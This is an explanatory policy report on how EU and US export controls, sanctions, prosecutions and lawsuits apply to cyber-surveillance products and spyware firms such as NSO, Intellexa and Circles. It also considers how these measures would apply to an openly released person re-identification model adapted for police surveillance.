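| EU definition of a cyber-surveillance item | No. Covert surveillance was not the main purpose of its design. | Possibly. It analyses stored footage for purposes that people do not know about. |
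| Rights groups' proposed entry on remote biometric identification | Probably. It distinguishes one person from many by appearance. | Yes |

The model alone falls outside the 2024 American entries because it compares people's general appearance, including their clothes and build. The exclusion for detection would not apply, since the model does much more than detect people. A model like SapiensID, which handles faces and bodies in a single network, would be harder to classify. Its developer would have to show that face matching was only one feature of a more general product.

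The answer can also change before the integrator has finished the system. Suppose the integrator retrains the model on footage from the police cameras and adjusts it to work with the face-matching software. The developer made the original weights for general use and would have done nothing differently, but the adapted copy might count as software specially designed for using a facial recognition system, which 3D980 would have covered. The adapted copy would also have surveillance as its main purpose under the EU definition.

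The integrator could avoid the proposed American entries by leaving out face matching, because the system would no longer be a facial recognition system. Officers could still use re-identification to trace a protester to her home address and so to her name, which would do much the same damage. The EU definition is better in this case because it applies to covert surveillance whether or not the software compares faces.

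However, none of these texts would require the integrator in the example to apply for a licence, because the integrator and the police are in the same country and the finished system never crosses a border. An export control could affect only the parts that come from abroad, and the model is free to download.

The face-matching software is the most promising part to control, because the integrator buys it from a commercial supplier. Under the 2024 proposal, an American supplier would have needed a licence to sell it to most countries, even if it had developed the software for airports. A European supplier of the same software might not need one, because the software was not designed mainly for covert surveillance.

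## How European authorities decide surveillance export licences

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), which took effect in September 2021, governs surveillance export licences. National authorities decide on individual licences, while the European Commission collects statistics and writes guidance. Article 5 of the regulation can cover unlisted products that meet the EU's definition of a cyber-surveillance item. Whether a particular sale of such a product needs a licence depends on what the exporter or the authorities know about the buyer.

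### What an exporter has to check

Suppose a foreign interior ministry orders a data-retention system, which stores intercepted communications so that police can search them later, from an Austrian company. The company starts with the EU control list, which has more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). The Commission identifies five of the listed items as cyber-surveillance items:

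- telecommunications interception systems
- internet surveillance systems
- tools for running intrusion software
- communication monitoring software, which police use to search intercepted data
- tools for breaking encryption or extracting data from a device

Exports of items on the EU list always need a licence. Data-retention systems were not on that list when SIPRI reviewed the rules in October 2024, although Germany and Spain had added them to their national lists. An Austrian company exporting such a system therefore has to consider Article 5.

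The Council of the European Union recommends four reviews:

1. Did the product's makers specially design it for covert surveillance?
2. Could someone misuse it for repression, either alone or as part of a larger system?
3. Who are the buyer and any distributors, what do they plan to do with it, and might they pass it on?
4. How can the company prevent or reduce the harm it has identified?

A report that someone has misused a similar product is one warning sign in the second review. In the third, the exporter should check whether the buyer has close ties to a repressive government or has sold to countries that used surveillance tools for repression. Exporters have to screen their transactions, but the Council only "encourages" these reviews.

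If the company concludes that the ministry intends to use the system for repression or other serious abuses, it must notify the Austrian authority. This duty covers only products that are not on the control list. Human Rights Watch wants the EU to extend it, so that a company selling a listed interception system would also have to report evidence of likely misuse.

### When an exporter is "aware"

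The duty to notify applies only if the exporter is "aware" of the intended misuse, which the Council interprets as positive knowledge. The Austrian company might learn one of three things about the ministry:

- **The country has a poor human rights record, but nothing links this purchase to abuse.** The company probably has no duty to notify, because the risk is still theoretical.
- **Journalists report that the ministry used a similar system to find and arrest opposition members.** This is a warning sign, and the company should investigate. Whether the report alone makes the company "aware" is unclear.
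- **The ministry's order asks for a way to search the messages of opposition members.** The company is aware and must notify the authority.

National offices may treat the middle case differently. Human Rights Watch quotes a BAFA leaflet warning that wilfully ignoring obvious signs "may be tantamount to awareness". A German company that had read the journalists' report and asked no questions would therefore be taking a legal risk.

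CDT Europe, a digital-rights group, told the Commission that the guidance on theoretical risks may create a loophole. The duty to report also depends on what a company finds, so a careful exporter is more likely than a careless competitor to find something it must report. BAFA's warning reduces the careless competitor's advantage only where the signs are obvious.

SIPRI reported in 2024 that exporters and authorities had made little use of Article 5, probably in part because exporters did not understand how to apply it. After the Commission published draft guidelines in 2023, businesses and others asked for practical examples and case studies. The final guidelines name some types of product but include no case studies.

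### How officials assess the buyer

If the company applies for a licence, Austrian officials weigh the same kinds of factor as BAFA did for the IMSI-catcher. They consider the buyer's human rights record because Article 15 of the regulation makes the EU's common position on arms exports part of the assessment. The common position requires governments to apply a clear-risk test and to take special care with countries where UN or European bodies have documented serious human rights violations.

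Under the common position, internal repression includes torture, arbitrary detention, disappearances and other major violations of human rights. Surveillance tools usually help the police commit these abuses, so officials have to predict what the police will do with the information. The Council adds that unlawful surveillance can itself violate rights such as privacy and free assembly. Violations are usually "serious" if they are widespread or systematic, but a single case can be serious if its effects are severe enough.

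Officials look at the records of the buyer and the country. SIPRI criticises the official guide to the common position because it is written for military equipment and does not explain how to assess a government's past use of surveillance tools. An official considering a data-retention system would need to know, for example, whether police must get a judge's permission before searching the stored messages.

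The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has supported a stricter approach, according to Human Rights Watch. Governments would stop granting licences for surveillance technology until they could ensure either that technical limits confined the tools to lawful uses or that exports went only to countries where an independent court had to authorise their use. An EU office can approve a sale to a country without such a court if it finds no clear risk.

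EU licensing authorities share information about refusals. If Austria refuses a sale, officials in other member states can find the decision and consult Austria when they receive an application for an essentially identical transaction. This makes it harder for a buyer to get around a refusal by trying suppliers in one country after another.

### What the licensing figures show

In 2024 national authorities received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations. Of these, 233 were for telecommunications interception systems, 46 for communication monitoring software and 18 for intrusion software. The Commission's totals for the last two years are:

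| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences issued | 330 | 293 |
| Denials | 20 | 13 |
| Total decisions | 350 | 306 |
| Denials as a share of decisions | 5.7% | 4.2% |

The Commission notes that denials "appeared to be decreasing", but the fall in the denial rate is small enough to be due to chance, since seven more denials in 2024 would have raised the rate to 6.5%.

Officials refused surveillance exports more often than other dual-use exports. For other items in 2024, the Commission counted 487 denials and 18,549 individual licences, a denial rate of about 2.6%. The comparison is rough because some denials may have concerned other types of licence.

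Denial rates do not show how strict the authorities are. A company may not bid for a contract with a repressive government because it expects a refusal. Another may ask an official informally, learn that its application would probably fail, and never submit it. Neither case appears in the figures, so a strict office with a clear policy could have a low denial rate, as would an office that approves almost everything.

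Information about the approved buyers would help distinguish the two, but the Commission does not publish it. It lists the destinations of applications but publishes approvals and refusals only as EU totals.

The figures support SIPRI's view that Article 5 is rarely used. The three largest categories account for 297 of the 320 applications, and all three are on the control list. The other 23 include applications for internet surveillance systems and decryption tools, which are also listed, so fewer than 23 were for unlisted products if authorities counted each application once. The figures exclude company notifications when the authority decides that no licence is necessary.

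### What Human Rights Watch learned from national records

Human Rights Watch tried to obtain the missing details between November 2024 and February 2026. It researched the licensing system and sent freedom of information requests to authorities in all 27 EU countries and to the Commission, asking for the licensing data that governments had reported to the Commission.

Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden supplied documents. Eight authorities, including those of two Belgian regions, replied that they had reported no exports of cyber-surveillance items in the last five years. France did not answer, and the others refused, including Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among the largest exporters. The findings therefore provide little evidence about the countries where most of the trade probably takes place.

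The documents were hard to interpret because of the way the Commission had asked for the data. Each government filled in four spreadsheets:

1. applications by type of technology
2. applications by destination
3. the total number of licences granted
4. the total number of denials and their value

A government that licensed spyware for one country and interception equipment for another would list both technologies and both countries, but not which technology was licensed for which country.

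Poland's data for 2023 was an exception because Polish authorities had received applications only for telecommunications interception systems and had refused none. They must therefore have licensed exports of those systems to every country on the list of destinations, including Rwanda. Human Rights Watch reports that Rwandan authorities have used the spyware Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017.

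Bulgaria reported licences rather than applications. Human Rights Watch concluded from its data that Bulgaria had licensed intrusion software, interception systems or both for export to Azerbaijan in 2022. Researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and activists.

Human Rights Watch describes both cases as exports, but a licence does not prove that a company delivered anything. The data does not identify the companies, the exact products or the agencies meant to receive them. It shows only that officials in two EU countries approved sales to governments with documented records of abusive surveillance.

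Sweden's case shows that even the national records can be incomplete. Its licensing office reported no applications for 2023 and withheld the figures for 2022, citing secrecy. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that extract data from locked phones, and trade data shows exports to India every year from 2023. The office explained that such tools may fall outside the definition of cyber-surveillance items because they were not specially designed for covert surveillance. Human Rights Watch found no specific evidence that anyone in India had misused them.

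### Bulgaria's licences for Circles

Human Rights Watch (2026) obtained Bulgarian export licences from 2018 to 2023 for Circles, a Bulgaria-based surveillance company affiliated with NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. Bulgaria approved sales to customers in 15 countries, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Mexico, Morocco, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates. The customers included intelligence services, armed forces, police, regional governments and private companies.

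The licences described four products: one that collected phone users' locations, one that intercepted voice calls remotely, one that could change a particular device's internet address, probably to help intercept its traffic, and a line of IMSI-catchers. These records are much more informative than the national totals because they link a company and its products to particular destinations.

Human Rights Watch checked the files' metadata and found that their export codes matched data the Bulgarian ministry had released. It noted that researchers had found authorities using similar technology against journalists or civil society in eight of the 15 countries. It did not know whether Circles had delivered its products to any of these countries, and the company did not answer its letters.

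Some of the licences predate the current regulation, which took effect in September 2021, so not all of them are evidence of how well it works. But the common position, with its clear-risk test, dates from 2008. Zach Campbell, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, said that governments were issuing licences "seemingly without conducting serious human rights due diligence". The licences don't show how officials reached their decisions, so the approvals could also mean that officials assessed the risk and gave it little weight.

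### How the governments and the Commission replied

Poland's economic development ministry said several agencies had examined the Rwandan sale for the risk of human rights violations and found none. The ministry did not explain how it had weighed Rwanda's use of spyware. Officials may have trusted this particular customer, or they may have required stronger evidence of misuse than the country's general record.

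Bulgaria's economy minister said the country did not allow exports that contradicted its human rights commitments and had "zero tolerance for abuses". The ministry would not discuss the Azerbaijani licences, citing commercial secrecy. Without the reasons for each decision, outsiders cannot check either government's claim.

The Commission replied that EU countries are "solely responsible" for licensing decisions, as the regulation provides. It is more clearly responsible for the published data, because its 2024 guidelines told governments to report technologies separately from destinations. It defended this by saying that only a few companies exported such items, so combined data might reveal their identities or breach commercial confidentiality. When officials in the Netherlands and Slovenia asked how to answer the information requests, the Commission supplied text for a refusal, and both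 countries used it almost word for word.

Human Rights Watch argues that the regulation requires combined data and does not justify this secrecy. Article 26 requires information on applications by item, issuing country and destination, but not company names. However, the regulation's preamble recognises a need to protect commercial confidentiality and to prevent foreign suppliers from taking advantage of refusals. In a country with one exporter of interception systems, naming the technology and destination could identify the company.

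The concern about foreign suppliers is a good reason to be careful about publishing refusals, since a competitor could approach a customer that the EU had turned away. The concern is weaker for approvals, because the customer already has a licensed European supplier. The Commission could publish approvals by technology and destination, perhaps after a delay, and keep the details of refusals confidential.

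### The review of the regulation

In June 2026 the Commission announced the start of an evaluation that could address these problems. Its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October. The evaluation covers the whole regulation, including Article 5, and the Commission must report its findings to the European Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. According to Hamamoto's *EU Dual-Use Regulation 2026–2028 Evaluation Explained* (2026), the evaluation period ends in September 2028, so any new law is probably several years away.

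Human Rights Watch wants governments to report every application to export surveillance technology, including the exporter, customer, destination and value, as well as the decision and the reasons for it. SIPRI proposes smaller changes, such as giving exporters case studies and covering surveillance risks in the guide to the common position. The Commission could make SIPRI's changes without amending Article 5, but they would not reveal which sales governments had approved.

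The evaluation also has commercial aims, including reducing unnecessary burdens on trade and making European industry more competitive, according to *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs. *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, from Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, mentions the regulation's ability to respond to new technology. The Commission could consider open-weight models under that topic, although neither ministry mentions them.

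### Assessing a release that has no buyer

In the EU version of the example, a European developer plans to post the model's weights on a public website. The release could count as an export even without a sale, because the regulation defines exporters to include anyone who makes software available electronically to people outside the EU (text published by the compliance company Respectus). But the model alone does not meet the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, so Article 5 would not apply.

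If an office wanted to assess the release anyway, it would lack most of the information it uses to assess a sale:

| What officials examine | IMSI-catcher sold to a foreign police force | Public release of the example model |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Its design and capabilities | Its design and capabilities |
| Advertised purpose | Intercepting phones | Sport, film and care |
| Customer | A named police force | Anyone who downloads the model |
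| Destination | One country | Every country with internet access |
| Intended use | Stated in an end-use certificate | Unknown |
| Risk of passing it on | Depends on the customer | Anyone can copy it |
| Control after approval | Officials can refuse later orders | Nobody can recall the copies |

Officials could properly assess only the first two rows. They could test how well the model follows people across cameras and read the developer's advertisements. They could also look for reports of police using similar models. But they could not check the integrator or its police customer, because neither would have contacted the developer before the release.

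The developer would not have to notify the authority either. The developer might realise that some police force could use the model against protesters, but that risk is only theoretical without facts about a particular user.

An authority can require a licence for a cyber-surveillance item even if it only "may be intended" for repression. If intelligence officers learned of the integrator's plan before the release, and the model met the definition of a cyber-surveillance item, the authority could use this power. But it would have to decide on the release as a whole, because a public download cannot be withheld from one police force.

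The clear-risk test would also work badly for such a decision. Suppose that each person who downloads the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it for repression. No office would refuse a single sale because of so small a risk. If 10,000 people download the model independently, the chance that at least one of them misuses it is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

With 50,000 downloads, the chance that at least one user will misuse the model is more than 99%. A licensing office that counted misuse by any user would therefore refuse almost every popular model that could help with surveillance, including those mostly useful for sport or care. An office that required evidence against a particular user would approve nearly all of them. Neither approach would separate the more dangerous models from the others.

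Officials could instead ask how much the release would add to what police can already obtain. They would have to compare the model's accuracy and ease of use with those of existing models, such as Alibaba's, which the integrator can download regardless of what the EU decides. This comparison may be useful, but it requires judging the technology, and the EU's 415 licensing staff mostly have experience of judging sales.

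The EU approves most dual-use trade without examining each buyer. Of the 133,470 authorisations and notifications in 2024, 89,388 fell under EU general authorisations. Almost all of these exports used an authorisation limited to ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and Norway, so a model that anyone anywhere could download would not qualify for it.

Licensing could become useful again if the integrator contacted the developer after the release. Suppose the integrator asked for a private version adapted to the police force's cameras and explained that the police wanted to find government critics. The developer would then know the customer, destination and intended use. The adapted version might also count as specially designed for covert surveillance, in which case the developer would have to notify the authority before sending it. The authority could stop that export, but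 the integrator would still have the public weights and could try to adapt them itself.

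## Enforcement against spyware and camera companies

A licensing office can refuse a sale only if a company applies for a licence, and officials in Bulgaria and Poland approved some sales to governments with records of abusive surveillance. Governments and victims need other ways to act when a company sells without a licence or its spyware is found on a journalist's phone. Since 2016 they have withdrawn a licence, prosecuted executives, cut companies off from American technology, frozen assets and sued for damages. These measures helped close one major spyware company and weakened another. Most others are still trading, some under new names or owners.

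### Italy and Hacking Team

Hacking Team, the Milan company behind Remote Control System, held a global export licence that let it sell to a list of approved countries without seeking approval for each customer. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, and journalists found Sudan and Ethiopia among its customers. On 31 March 2016 Italy's economic development ministry revoked the global licence. The ministry did not have to prove a crime, because EU dual-use rules allow a national authority to cancel a licence it has granted.

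The company could still sell inside the EU and apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere. The leak had already hurt its business by putting its source code on the internet, where antivirus companies could study it. The ministry's decision also hurt the business, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

Hacking Team lost its export licence in 2016, but the business still sold spyware to governments under a new owner and name. The Italian company InTheCyber bought it in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025, the security company Kaspersky reported that it had found Memento's new spyware, Dante, while investigating attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. Memento's chief executive confirmed to TechCrunch that the spyware was his company's and blamed a government customer for using an outdated version.

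### Criminal cases in Germany, France and Greece

Of the three best-known prosecutions of surveillance companies, only the German one concerns an illegal export. In 2017 a fake website aimed at supporters of Turkey's opposition offered a phone app that contained FinFisher's FinSpy spyware. Four press freedom and civil rights groups filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and investigators searched the company's premises the next year.

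Munich prosecutors say FinFisher agreed in January 2015 to supply spyware to Turkey's intelligence service for about €5 million, without a licence. The EU's control on intrusion software tools had taken effect weeks earlier. The prosecutors moved to seize money from the company's accounts, and FinFisher filed for insolvency and closed in early 2022. In May 2023, more than a year after the company closed, they charged four former managers with breaking German foreign trade law.

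Amesys made its Libyan sales before the Wassenaar control on internet surveillance systems existed, so French prosecutors could not use the control and turned to the law on torture instead. According to Human Rights Watch, a Paris court indicted four executives in 2021 for complicity in acts of torture in Libya and Egypt. By then, the Amesys surveillance business had become Nexa Technologies. The cases were still open in May 2026, about 15 years after reporters exposed the Libyan sales. This kind of charge requires proof that the surveillance contributed to the torture of particular people, which is much harder to show than a missing licence.

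Intellexa, a group of companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sells the spyware Predator. In 2022 the Greek journalist Thanasis Koukakis and the opposition leader Nikos Androulakis discovered that someone had targeted their phones with it. Amnesty International's *Greece* (2026) reports that on 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian, his business partner Sara Hamou, the Intellexa executive Felix Bitzios, and Yiannis Lavranos, whose company allegedly procured Predator.

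None of the charges involved exports. The court convicted the four of unlawfully accessing information systems, violating the confidentiality of communications and interfering with personal data. The Press Project's *Predator wiretapping trial* reports that five of the 87 phones belonged to people who had clicked on a bait link, including Koukakis. The court therefore treated those five as completed offences and the other 82 as attempts. The charge of unlawful access required a complaint from the victim, and the judge accepted only seven. Many victims of covert surveillance do not learn of it in time to complain.

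Each defendant was sentenced to 126 years and eight months. Greek law caps time served for these offences at eight years, and the court suspended the sentences until the appeal. The appeal is set for 11 December 2026, and To Vima's *Greece Wiretapping Case Appeal Set for December 2026* reports warnings from parties supporting the prosecution that some offences could become time-barred. ICIJ's *Greek court convicts Intellexa founder Tal Dilian, three others in wiretapping scandal* (2026) reports that John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the case the first in which an executive of a mercenary spyware company had been convicted and sentenced to prison.

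The buyer has so far escaped enforcement. Dilian rejects the verdict, and The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that he argues the technology went only to governments, which were responsible for how they used it. He has since stated in a court document that he lawfully sold Predator to Greek state authorities, according to Skai.gr's *ΠΑΣΟΚ και ΣΥΡΙΖΑ ζητούν παρέμβαση της Δικαιοσύνης για τους ισχυρισμούς Ντίλιαν* (2026). The Greek government denies buying or using it.

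The Press Project's *Prosecutor refuses to reopen Predator wiretapping scandal file* reports that Greece's Supreme Court cleared the intelligence service and political officials in July 2024, and that a prosecutor later refused to reopen the file. *Υποκλοπές* (Κοντοπούλου, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court prosecutor's office also shelved an intelligence official's complaint of espionage on 17 November 2026. However, the trial court sent its records to the Athens prosecutor to examine possible espionage by the four defendants and others, so a further case is possible.

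In Poland, prosecutors are investigating the use of spyware rather than its sale. On 1 December 2026 they announced charges against nine people in connection with Pegasus, which Poland's previous governing party allegedly used against the opposition (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). The current prime minister, Donald Tusk, says he was a target. Such a case is much more likely after a change of government.

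### Companies on the Entity List

The US Entity List restricts a company's purchases of American technology, such as chips and software. A listed company can still sell its own products, generally including to Americans. A committee of several US departments decides on additions, and it can list an organisation for acting against American foreign policy interests, without a trial or conviction.

BIS first added major surveillance companies to the Entity List in October 2019. The additions were the video camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, four other Chinese companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. BIS cited their role in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities there. For most items, it adopted a presumption of denial, meaning officials refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a good reason to grant it.

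In November 2021, BIS added two Israeli spyware companies, NSO Group and Candiru, to the Entity List for supplying spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and others. Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) notes that a presumption of denial also applied to them. Candiru had already changed its registered name several times, so BIS listed four of its other names too. In July 2023, BIS added two Intellexa companies, in Greece and Ireland, and two Cytrox companies, in Hungary and North Macedonia. Cytrox developed the Predator spyware.

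Sandvine, a Canadian maker of equipment for inspecting internet traffic, shows what a company can do to get off the Entity List. BIS added it in February 2024 because the Egyptian government had used its products for mass web monitoring and censorship. Sandvine promised to leave 56 countries, had left 32 of them by October 2024, and agreed to give part of its profits to groups that defend internet freedom. BIS removed it that month, and the company later renamed itself AppLogic Networks.

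### Financial sanctions on Intellexa's people

Financial sanctions restrict far more than an Entity List entry. The US Treasury can freeze a person's American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, and foreign banks often avoid sanctioned customers. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Dilian, Hamou and five companies linked to Intellexa. In September it added others, including Bitzios, the executive Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, whose company allegedly held the distribution rights to Predator. The legal basis was Executive Order 13694, which covers harmful cyber activity, according to Global Sanctions' *US adds 10 to Iran and non-proliferation sanctions lists* (2025).

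On 30 December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou, Harpaz and Gambazzi. The announcement gave no reason (The Hacker News, 2025), but the Treasury later told Reuters that the three had petitioned for reconsideration and had "demonstrated measures to separate themselves from the Intellexa Consortium" (Satter). Dilian and Bitzios remained under sanctions.

Eight weeks later the Athens court convicted Hamou. The court was judging acts from 2020 and 2021, and she may have left the business since then, so the conviction does not prove the Treasury wrong. ICIJ reports that she has founded a skincare company in Portugal. But the Treasury has not published its evidence that she left, so outsiders cannot check it. Five Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, asked the Treasury and State Departments to brief Congress on the decision (Office of Senator Michael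 Bennet, 2026).

### WhatsApp's lawsuit and the Greek victims

WhatsApp sued NSO in a California federal court in October 2019, after NSO's customers targeted about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp. The suit relied on federal and state laws against computer hacking and on WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO argued that its government customers operated Pegasus and that it had no access to the results. WhatsApp argued that NSO ran much of the operation itself, which would make NSO a hacker rather than a supplier.

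The judge found NSO liable in December 2024. The following May, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. In October 2025 the judge ruled that the punitive award was excessive and limited it to nine times the compensation:

9 × $444,719 ≈ $4 million

The judge also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*). The ban may matter more than the damages. NSO had told the court that a ban would threaten the whole company, because WhatsApp is one of the most useful routes into a phone. NSO appealed.

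In Greece, eight people whose phones contained traces of Predator have sued Intellexa and 13 individuals, including Dilian, according to The Straits Times. They want €1 million each, and the hearing is due in April 2027. Their case will test whether ordinary victims can win damages from a spyware company without WhatsApp's engineers, who could trace the attacks, or its money for years of litigation.

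### Effects on the spyware companies

NSO is the best evidence that listing can damage a company. Within weeks of the November 2021 listing, the credit rating agency Moody's downgraded NSO and warned that it might default on about $500 million of debt. In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris dropped talks to buy NSO's technology after the White House objected. NSO also cut about 100 jobs and changed its chief executive. At the WhatsApp trial, the new chief executive testified that NSO had lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024. He was trying to persuade the jury that the company could not afford large damages, but the earlier downgrade also suggests that NSO was in financial trouble.

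The Entity List was only one cause of NSO's difficulties. A group of newspapers had published an investigation into Pegasus in July 2021, and Apple sued NSO in the same month as the listing. The listing gave banks and buyers another, official reason to stay away. NSO survived, and in October 2025 it confirmed that American investors had bought control of it. Its role in its customers' surveillance is still disputed. In December 2026, Tusk alleged that NSO had full access to what Poland's previous government had collected with Pegasus. NSO has long denied having such access, but it did not respond to Starks's request for comment.

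Intellexa kept operating despite both American lists. Amnesty International's Security Lab, which examines phones for spyware, found that Predator was used to hack the Angolan journalist Teixeira Cândido in May 2024, two months after the first sanctions, and to target a human rights lawyer in Pakistan in summer 2025. Existing customers may have been using software they had already bought, so these cases do not prove new sales. But spyware needs frequent updates as phone makers fix the flaws it exploits, which suggests that someone was still supporting Predator.

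| Company | Main measure | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team | Italy revoked its global licence, 2016 | New owner and new name, Memento Labs, with new spyware |
| FinFisher | German seizure of funds and criminal charges | Insolvency and closure in 2022 |
| Amesys, later Nexa | French indictments, 2021 | Cases still open in May 2026 |
| NSO Group | Entity List, 2021, and WhatsApp's lawsuit | Debt crisis, losses and American owners |
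| Candiru | Entity List, 2021 | Reported sale to new investors in 2025 |
| Intellexa | Entity List, sanctions and Greek convictions | Infections continued into 2025, appeal due in December 2026 |
| Sandvine | Entity List, 2024 | Withdrew from many countries, and BIS removed it |

People in this industry also move between companies. According to The Record's *Bulgaria allowed surveillance tech firm to sell products to repressive regimes*, Dilian co-founded Circles, the company that received the Bulgarian licences, before he founded Intellexa. Sanctions and prosecutions aimed at individuals have an advantage here, because a measure against one company leaves its founders free to start another.

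### Camera makers before and after listing

The camera makers' sales did not collapse after the listing. The table gives their annual revenue in billions of yuan, taken from their published accounts. The last full year before the listing was 2018.

| Company | 2018 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | 49.8 | 57.7 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| Dahua | 23.7 | 26.1 | 32.8 | 32.2 |
| SenseTime | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

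Hikvision's revenue grew by about 36% a year between 2013 and 2018 but only about 11% a year between 2018 and 2024, and its profit fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2024. Its addition to the US Entity List could explain part of the slowdown by making parts more expensive. But the company was also becoming too large to keep growing so fast, and Chinese local governments, which buy many of its cameras, were short of money.

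Other American measures directly restricted sales by Hikvision and Dahua. Congress barred federal agencies from buying their equipment, starting in August 2019, and in November 2022 the US communications regulator stopped approving new models for sale. A fall in the companies' American sales would be evidence of the effects of these bans rather than of the Entity List.

The listing affected the supply of parts, but Hikvision had time to prepare. News outlets reported in May 2019 that a listing was possible, and Hikvision roughly doubled its inventory that year, to about 11 billion yuan. It then replaced many American components with parts from China or other countries. Ordinary cameras do not need the most advanced chips, so substitutes were easier to find than they would be for a company training large AI models.

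The chip controls that followed make a clean comparison impossible. In 2020 the United States restricted the manufacture of chips for Huawei, whose subsidiary HiSilicon had supplied much of the camera industry. In October 2022 it restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to all Chinese customers. After that, a company like SenseTime, which trains large models, would have struggled to get those chips whether or not it was listed.

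SenseTime and Megvii suffered more financially, at least at first. In December 2021, SenseTime postponed its Hong Kong share sale after the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, a separate measure from the Entity List. It completed the sale weeks later with mostly Chinese backers, raising about $740 million. Megvii applied to list in Hong Kong in August 2019, two months before BIS added it to the Entity List, but never listed there. In 2024 it also withdrew its application to list in Shanghai.

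### How much listing achieves

Supporters of listing can point to NSO, which lost lenders and an American buyer, and to Sandvine, which changed its behaviour. Both companies wanted Western money, suppliers and customers, which a listing directly threatens. A listing also takes effect without a trial and can reach a company whose own government approves of its sales, as Israel did when it licensed NSO's exports.

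The Chinese camera makers had a large home market, government support and domestic suppliers that could replace many foreign parts. For such companies, a listing mainly moves business from American suppliers to Chinese ones. It may still slow the camera makers down, and it stops American firms from contributing to their products, which is a reasonable aim in itself. But there is little evidence that the listings reduced the number of surveillance cameras in Xinjiang or anywhere else.

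Intermediaries can also undermine a listing. In November 2026 the United States restricted shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, over suspicions that AI chips had been diverted to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). Lawmakers asked why the restrictions had taken so long.

The timing of additions to the list depends partly on diplomacy. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, reported in June that an American interagency panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By then, the list had not been updated since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting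 China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. A surveillance company that expects such delays has less reason to change its behaviour than Sandvine had.

American lists also do not bind other governments. TechNadu's *Bulgaria Let Circles Export Surveillance Tech to Repressive Regimes* reports that Bulgarian records covering 2018 to 2023 include licensed exports to NSO itself. Governments have begun to coordinate through the Pall Mall Process, a British and French initiative on commercial hacking tools. In November 2026, 14 states, including the United States, Germany and Italy, backed guidelines for spyware companies, but Greece did not, according to Ta Nea's *Μια δύσκολη εξίσωση πριν από το Εφετείο για τις υποκλοπές* (2026).

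Listing seems worth using against companies that depend on Western finance or suppliers, but weak against others. FinFisher's closure suggests that seizing a company's money can work faster than a listing or a conviction, but seizure requires a prosecutor with power over the company's accounts.

### Enforcement against the integrator

The integrator in the example is an identifiable seller because it has a customer and a contract, whereas the developer has sold nothing. The table shows whether each tool could be used against the integrator.

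| Tool | Whom officials or victims must identify | Could it reach the integrator? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence withdrawal | An exporter with a licence | No. It sells at home and needs no export licence. |
| Prosecution for illegal export | A seller who sent a controlled item abroad | No, unless it later sells the system to another country |
| Prosecution for abuse or torture | Managers, and victims harmed through the system | Only if local prosecutors act or a foreign court has jurisdiction |
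| Entity List | A company or police body, by name | Yes |
| Financial sanctions | A person or company, by name | Yes |
| Civil suit | A defendant, and a court willing to hear the case | Possibly, if victims can prove what happened |

The closest precedent is the 2019 listing of the Chinese companies, because BIS acted against them for helping police in their own country and did not need to show that any surveillance system had crossed a border. BIS could list the integrator and its police customer in the same way. The listing would make it harder for the integrator to buy American graphics processors or face-matching software. Sanctions could cut its owners off from many banks, but neither measure would remove the copy of the model that the integrator had already downloaded.

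Local prosecutors are unlikely to charge a company for serving their own police, at least until the government changes. The main Greek charges would also not fit, since police who analyse footage from their own cameras do not break into anyone's device. The charge of interfering with personal data is a closer fit, but only in countries that have such a law and apply it to the police.

WhatsApp could sue because NSO had sent its attacks through WhatsApp's servers, in breach of WhatsApp's terms of service. An integrator that builds a released perception model into a surveillance system runs the model on its own computers, so the developer has no similar evidence of intrusion. The developer could sue for breach of the model's licence if the licence prohibited that use, but it would first have to learn about the system.

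Finding the integrator may be the biggest obstacle. Researchers discovered Predator and Pegasus through malicious links and traces of the spyware on victims' phones. A camera system leaves nothing on the phone of a protester it identifies. Evidence would have to come from police tenders, leaked documents, a former employee or a court case in which the police revealed how they had found someone.

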